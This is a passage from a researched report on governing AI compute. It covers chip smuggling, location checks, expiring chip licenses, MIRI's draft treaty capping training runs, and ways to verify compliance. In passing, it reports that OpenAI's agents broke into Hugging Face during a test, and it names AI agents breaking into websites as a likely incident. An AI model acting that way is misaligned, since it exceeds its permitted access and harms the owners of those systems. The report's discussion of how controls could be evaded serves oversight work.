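Investigators can also follow purchases and company ownership. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and resale in Southeast Asia, and mapped the ownership of one importer with $4.6 billion in chips. This tracing shows how the trade works but does not measure its total size.

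Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024. They would have made up 10% of China's training capacity and 6% of its inference capacity, but higher estimates raise those shares to 40% and 30%. Estimates that differ by a factor of four or five can't show whether enforcement is improving. Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant, but the criminal cases alone make that hard to believe unless most of the allegations are false.

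Smugglers can also target chip manufacturers. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's products would not have stopped that. The November 2026 rule addresses this problem by requiring a license for certain chips unless BIS recognizes their designer as approved or authorized.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

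In most of the smuggling cases, a company exports chips legally to one country and someone then moves them to another. A location check would reveal the move. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals often can't get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

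A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number proves that nobody prepared the answer in advance. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

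If the server gets the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For example, if the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a 10-millisecond answer rules out mainland China, because even Hainan, the large island at China's southern end, is about 1,900 km from Singapore. A smuggler could put a relay in Malaysia that forwards the message to a chip in Shenzhen, but the answer would arrive later because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

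A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip that answers in 30 milliseconds might be in China or might just have a bad connection. Checks are also harder near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that it is outside China. Using several servers helps, but some chips would still need an inspection.

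*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that a software-only version is feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. But if someone extracts a chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can respond in its place. A chip in a crate can't respond at all, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video if something looks wrong. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip, so a Chinese company training a model on chips in Malaysia would pass.

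The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, according to the article. But Nvidia had already built location software that relies on communication delays, and on November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. This makes it difficult to argue that the technology doesn't exist, though no public test has established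 whether it can withstand a well-funded smuggler.

### Licenses that expire

A location check can show officials that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a design in which each chip would stop working without an up-to-date license from a regulator.

The license is a small file that names one chip and carries the regulator's digital signature. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, checks the signature and allows a limited amount of use. When the allowance runs out, the firmware disables the chip until the owner loads a new license. The owner can load the file from a memory stick, which is why Petrie calls the scheme "offline". A smuggled chip would work until its license ran out, and the regulator would then refuse to renew it.

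The owner of a chip must not be able to remove the check from its firmware. Petrie lists three hardware features this requires: the chip must accept only firmware signed by its maker, block a return to older versions that lack the check, and keep its records in secure memory that the owner can't reset. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, so he thinks a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within about a year. Someone with laboratory equipment could still break the protection on a single chip, but Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips that a large training run needs.

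The Chip Security Act would not introduce such licenses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocate's defense of the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. Foster has announced a bill for 2027 that would go further by requiring advanced processors to verify a license before operating.

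### A national lead or enforceable safety rules

Supporters of these measures have two purposes, which call for different rules. One is to keep the United States ahead of China. This is the stated aim of the January 2026 rule, which cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The other is to make later safety rules, such as a cap on training runs, enforceable. Regulators would know who holds large numbers of chips and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

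To maintain a national lead, the United States only needs to have more chips than China. The 50% limit on H200 shipments follows this logic. If American sales double, the amount that Nvidia may sell to China doubles too, with no cap on the total. A safety rule would have to cover chips in both countries, but neither export controls nor the Chip Security Act covers chips that stay in the United States. The abandoned diffusion rule came closest to serving both purposes, because it offered large clusters to foreign buyers who accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Location checks and expiring licenses could serve either purpose, depending on which chips have them and who runs the system.

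### Objections

Chipmakers complain first about lost sales. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, and license requirements imposed in 2025 led to a $5.5 billion charge. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese market could reach about $50 billion. But RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's revenue grew 73% in a quarter with almost no sales in China.

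A more serious objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Chinese government is supporting Huawei, Cambricon and other rivals of Nvidia, and in The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*, Nvidia's finance chief warns that these companies could disrupt the global industry in the long term. Supporters of the controls can point out that when the US offered H200s, the Chinese government held them back to protect domestic chips, so more sales might not have kept China dependent on American ones. However, China made that choice after three years of American restrictions, which may be part of the reason for it. China's move to its own chips matters most for safety rules, because a Chinese chip made without American technology would have no American location check or license, and a treaty would need China's cooperation to count it.

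Added functions also carry security and privacy risks. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A delay check needs only a chip's identity and the timing of its answer, so it reveals little beyond a rough location. Expiring licenses are riskier because whoever controlled the signing key could shut down data centers in other countries by withholding renewals, and a thief with the key could issue licenses to smugglers. Foreign customers therefore have good reason to worry about expiring licenses even if they trust Nvidia.

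Finally, the controls may make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits for AI. China is unlikely to welcome monitoring technology that its rival designed to hold it back. However, the United States can also use export controls to bargain. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, after China suspended restrictions on rare earths. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the two decisions to trade talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. But if the United States trades the controls for minerals, China has less reason to believe that they are about safety.

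## A treaty limit on the size of training runs

Export controls restrict what other countries can buy, but the country that imposes them can still train models of any size. A treaty could set one limit for everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

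Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

### What the draft would forbid

The rules for a new model depend on the size of the training run:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
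- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and show its code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

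The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the draft would ban many runs too small to trigger the EU's stricter duties.

A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall downloaded copies, so Scher and colleagues want the cap to stop people from making them much more capable.

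Each country would also have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and, within 120 days, put it in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centers could stay where they are. Each country would update its list of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

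An owner might try to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster into small groups. The draft therefore counts chips together if they are in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job over a network.

Besides limiting chips, governments would ban or supervise research that makes training general-purpose models much more efficient, allows training across scattered sites, or produces better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research, though work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred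 are critical to the most advanced models.

The coalition would be run by an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. A country that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. If the matter remained unresolved, the council could order an inspection on 24 hours' notice, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on its hardware.

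On paper, these procedures would make it easier to bomb a suspected American or Chinese data center than to inspect it. Because the council acts by consensus, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, lets a requested inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Under the MIRI draft, a party can take a Protective Action without the council's approval, and the council reviews it only afterwards. The draft does let both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other, and negotiators could change the voting rule.

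### How long 16 chips would take

The limit of 16 H100s is supposed to make a forbidden run impractically slow on chips that nobody monitors. At 16-bit precision, an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run uses 40% of that, a group of 16 chips performs:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the training time:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

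10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, and run at 50% of their peak speed. These assumptions are safer for judging the treaty, since a cheater would choose the fastest method that works. Under either set of assumptions, somebody with 16 hidden chips could easily do a run that the treaty requires inspectors to approve, but would need years for one that it bans.

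The post-training cap is easier to evade. At the same speeds, 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on the MIRI assumptions. Someone could download a strong model, train it further in secret, and exceed the cap within a few months using a cluster too small to require declaration. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit might have to drop to eight. They hesitate to start lower because small clusters are hard to find, and because few individuals own 16 H100s but more would own one or two.

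### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand

Three other plans, all published in 2025, propose much higher caps. They are *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, who had already called for a compute cap in 2023, and several co-authors; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds from all of these proposals, and the table below follows that comparison.

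| Proposal | Training banned above | License or monitoring from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License from 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License from 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

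If all of Colossus 2 were used for one training run at 40% of its 16-bit speed, it would reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and a cap of 10^27 in about 20 days. The higher cap was above every publicly known training run when these proposals appeared in 2025, so it would have let companies finish what they were doing but not go much further, while the MIRI cap would have stopped them immediately.

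Scher and colleagues chose a low cap mainly because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous. A cap that is too low would deprive the world of some useful models, but they think one that is too high could lead to everyone's death. They looked for a level at which models seemed harmless with the methods of 2025, and set the cap just below the training compute of some strong models of that year, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They also left a margin for better algorithms. At the rate they cite, efficiency triples each year, so a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years.

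Another reason is that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. The treaty would then have to police inference as well as training, and inspectors would need to know what each model was being asked to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence on their own, so they left most controls on inference out of the draft. Models have improved a lot since then, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A treaty signed now might need the more invasive controls they hoped to avoid.

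Governments can enforce a higher cap mostly by watching large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted size shrinks. A higher cap would also restrict companies less at the start, which might make it easier to negotiate. But it depends more on the licensing of runs below the cap. Both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would have regulators decide which runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP are safe, a judgment that Scher and colleagues think nobody can make reliably yet.

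Scher and colleagues call their four caps guesses that need more study, and none is based on a measurement of danger. The technical body could change the caps. Its director could tighten or loosen a cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Costs, power and research

A cap would have a serious economic cost. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would miss out on useful AI, that industry and financial markets would lose money, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that societies accept strict rules against much smaller risks, as in the nuclear industry. Under the treaty, companies could also still sell access to existing models and buy new chips to run them on, so a good deal of business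 could continue.

Much of this argument depends on the 10% figure, which researchers dispute. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. A much smaller chance could still justify a cap because the possible loss is so great. But the smaller the risk, the more it matters whether the treaty would prevent the disaster and whether enforcing it might start a war.

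Some critics accept a pause but think it need not last decades. They hope that AI systems somewhat better than today's could do the research on making superintelligence safe, so a short halt would be enough. Having AI systems do this research is one of the aims of Anthropic's alignment team. Scher and colleagues answer that such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They add that even if the technical problem proved easy, governments would want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

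But the draft would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide what everyone else may train, and amendments would take effect as soon as both agreed, without a vote by the other parties. Officials could also misuse the lists of researchers and the monitoring of data centers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and between one and ten people might control it. This answer is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't explain why France or India should accept a council without a seat for them. The draft leaves the council's membership open to negotiation.

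The research restrictions may be the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too, but see no alternative. If researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute, clusters small enough to escape monitoring will eventually be able to produce dangerous models, and governments would have to try to monitor home computers. A single advance could also suddenly reduce the compute needed for a given result, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven.

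In the United States, a ban on publishing such work might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In the closest precedent, the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such censorship was legal.

Enforcement would also be uneven. Most researchers obey the law and want to publish, so a ban would probably end most open research on better training methods fairly quickly. It would be harder to stop a government from running a secret project with its own scientists, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an alternative to neural networks.

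### Force against states that stay out

A cap fails if one capable country ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft's first tool against countries that don't join is restricting their access to chips. Only members could own large clusters, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. This could work well as long as TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers supply nearly everyone. Taiwan is a difficult case because China does not recognize its government. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

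A country could also join, build up its chip supply and then leave. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government set on building superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a treaty can do to stop a determined country. If it refused, the remaining members would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and war.

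Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that the six-month pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's letter a week earlier was too little. He called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He accepted that risk because he thought some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but that superintelligence would kill everyone.

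The MIRI draft makes this a legal procedure with limits. A country must have credible evidence, use no more force than necessary, and explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. It must first try measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain control of superintelligence, because it would then be at the rival's mercy. Each can therefore expect the others to sabotage any attempt, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with strikes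 on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage alone could keep countries from trying.

Deterrence by sabotage needs no signatures or Senate vote, but it gives governments no agreed definition of a violation. Under a treaty, an undeclared cluster or an unapproved run is a violation. Without a treaty, a government has to guess from intelligence how far along its rival is, and the rival has strong reason to hide or harden its data centers. Both sides could misjudge when to attack. Sabotage also only delays a project, so the attacker might have to repeat it for years.

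The precedents for both approaches come mostly from strong countries attacking weaker ones. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions. Force might therefore stop a small country that refused to join, but the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, would take an enormous risk by using it against each other.

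Advocates also disagree about how openly to discuss military action. Scher and colleagues include it in the text because they think a clear threat deters better and clear limits reduce abuse. The podcaster Liron Shapira asked Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, whether governments should get bombs ready for rogue data centers. Harris answered that some things don't have to be said.

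### The prospects of an agreement between Washington and Beijing

Harris and his brother Edouard, the company's other founder, interviewed leading arms control negotiators about a treaty between the United States and China. They concluded that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are. In the interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority.

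The brothers do expect a different kind of deal after a disaster. Harris imagines an AI incident that cuts off electricity to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. Trump would then meet Xi and try to agree on a slowdown directly, but Harris says the technology to confirm China's compliance doesn't exist yet. He advises preparing the means of enforcement now.

The negotiators' opinion deserves weight on the politics of ratification, but it is a forecast based on present conditions, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The disaster scenario is more speculative. A deal between two leaders would also be too fragile for a cap that has to last for decades. President Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program in 2015 without a Senate vote, and Trump withdrew three years later.

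The US and Chinese governments have agreed to little so far. They held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the only one before 2026 according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. On September 25, 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese announcement, which is nearly identical but says "AI" throughout. Neither measure limits training runs, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

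On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the day before that summit, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

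Even the alert channel would first require domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger for an alert. California's narrow definition of an incident would miss many such break-ins.

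Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in six stages. The second includes an alert channel, annual confidential reports on powerful AI systems, the locations of data centers, and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on the cap begin in the third. The September agreement covers only the easiest part of the second stage, so a cap is still far away. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

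Analysts who want more cooperation don't expect a treaty soon either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the September talks to address the loss of control over AI but told readers not to expect the talks to produce a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and won't end in a single arms control treaty. One obstacle is that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and incomplete.

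Opponents of a binding deal argue that the United States would keep it and China would not. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports talks and voluntary norms but warns against any binding commitment. NIPP, a Virginia think tank on defense policy, goes further, claiming that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and knows that American courts would hold American companies to the rules. It cites Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. The MIRI draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centers and leave American intelligence free to look for hidden ones, so it does not depend on Chinese honesty. Whether that answers the objection depends on how much the inspectors could detect.

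## How a limit on compute would be checked

Under a treaty like MIRI's, the United States and China would each want evidence that the other was keeping to the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding unmonitored chips, such as older ones that a government never declared. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that monitored chips had received most of the attention, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

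### Weight snapshots and re-run training

A forbidden training run uses the same hardware as a permitted one, and no company wants to show a rival government its code and weights to prove which one it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to prove it while keeping them secret. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.)

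The design relies on training being nearly deterministic. The same starting weights, settings and sequence of data lead to almost the same final weights, so weights copied from a chip's memory in the middle of a run are a fingerprint of that run. The check would work like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy.
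2. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the weights and that doesn't reveal them. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run: the data in order, the settings, and full sets of weights saved along the way. At this stage the inspectors get only hashes of the transcript.
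4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must have a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. The owner loads that transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so software there repeats only a few segments, training from one saved set of weights to the next. The results should be close but not identical, because tiny hardware errors add up.
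6. The same software calculates the FLOP total, checks the data or tests the finished model. The inspectors learn only whether the run kept to the rules.

An illegal run leaves snapshots on most of the chips that took part, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Suppose somebody does a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days on H100s, at their peak 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP per second:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400 × 30) ≈ 3,860 chips

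If the world has 10 million such chips, 0.0386% of them took part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one during the month. For a 90% chance of picking at least one such chip, inspectors need about:

2.3 ÷ (0.000386 × 0.95) ≈ 6,300 inspections a month

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, used because the inspectors accept a one-in-ten chance of missing the run. The calculation gives about 76,000 inspections a year. Shavit's figure for a run of this size is 232,000, because he assumes future chips will be three times as fast, so a cheater would need only a third as many. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232,000 inspections would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

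The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the cap. On the same assumptions, the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP would require 2.3 million inspections a year and about 2,300 inspectors, while a cap of 10^27 FLOP would require two or three inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million, about twice what Shavit assumed, which would roughly double these figures.

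Shavit's method can also miss runs just above the limit. Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped in time. The method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, regulators would have to set the monitoring threshold below the legal limit.

The main unsolved problem is how to detect a fake transcript. Computer scientists had already studied "proof of learning", in which a developer shows that it trained a certain model, and others then found ways to fake the proof in the first version. The problem Shavit describes is harder because the owner has the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a fake than on the run itself. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. But in reinforcement learning the model produces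 much of its training data during the run, so a developer can't commit to that data in advance. Developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than they did in 2023.

Shavit would also require every run to begin from random weights generated in an agreed way, so that nobody could declare one long run as several short ones. Post-training begins from an existing model, so MIRI's separate cap on post-training would need a different check.

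Finally, the firmware can't reliably tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until someone finds a way to do this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and his guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. That might be enough for a company that wants to show good faith, but it would not satisfy a government that suspects a rival of cheating.

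### Power meters, network taps and security inside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to describe six "layers" of verification that could back each other up if one failed. One layer relies on security features inside AI chips, two on devices attached to the chips, and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies).

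A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and software checks whether the data fits the job the owner declared. The best version would have access to everything that individual chips send each other. But that traffic runs through proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the AI chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less. They also work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key.

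Power meters can help check whether a data center ran only the jobs it declared. Each job should take a certain time and use a certain amount of electricity. If the chips used much more electricity, or the jobs took unusually long, the chips were probably also doing undeclared work. The meters give only an estimate of the number of operations, so some computing will always remain unexplained. If the margin of error were 5% in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained computing could equal the work of 5,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the MIRI cap in about six days, but would need almost 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

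Baker and colleagues accept this imprecision because they are looking for violations that take thousands of advanced chips several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI cap, so most of their methods are too coarse for a cap that low.

Another approach is to prevent large training runs physically. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor limits on the connections between chips. An owner might divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a finished model sends to its users, but not the constant stream of corrections that chips exchange in training. The groups could keep serving customers but couldn't train a large model together. Inspectors would need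 to see the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they wouldn't need access to any code. One group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so this approach, too, works better with a higher cap.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of a model's weights or restrict which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if someone tampers with it.

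The chips already have some security features. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved firmware. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on their data and share only the result. Nvidia has built a version into its chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried the technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would stop a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

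The methods differ most in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | When it could be ready | Main weakness | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centers | Immediately | Countries must let them in | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | After little preparation | Depends on how many people know and whether they talk | Baker and colleagues |
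| Slow links between groups of chips | After minor changes to existing technology | Each group can still train smaller models | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | In under two years, for one design | Must resist tampering by a government | Scher and Thiergart |
| Power meters and network taps | No date given; some of the analysis is unsolved | Imprecise, and may take millions of devices | Baker and colleagues |
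| Advanced verification inside the chip | In a few years, on enough of the world's chips | Hard to repair if the hardware has a flaw | UN Scientific Advisory Board |

Experts disagree widely about the last row. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware that could settle disputes between governments. Optimists thought tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

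The estimate for the secure processor dates from November 2024, so one could exist by now if somebody had started right away. But in August 2026, a small group of engineers was still working on the technology that a slowdown would require, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). More money may follow, since some people who doubt that a slowdown is wise still want the tools. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They still want the American government to speed up work on verification so that an agreement is possible if it becomes necessary.

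For the next few years, then, checking compliance with a treaty would depend mainly on people with inside knowledge of AI projects. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many employees know about them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. A smaller project would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues expect their number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

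Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this part of enforcement solvable today. If inspectors can't work out what some chips are doing, they can have the operator cut the power and then confirm that the chips stay off. It's hard to dispute that this would work technically, but a data center without power can't run existing models either. That would undermine the promise that companies could keep selling access to those models, which made the cap easier to accept. Companies could keep doing so only if inspectors could check the chips' activity well enough to leave them on.

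### What inspected countries would have to reveal

Every check gives the other side some information. Model weights and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and governments worry about spies posing as inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even basic facts, such as where a country's chips are and how many it has, could reveal other strategic information.

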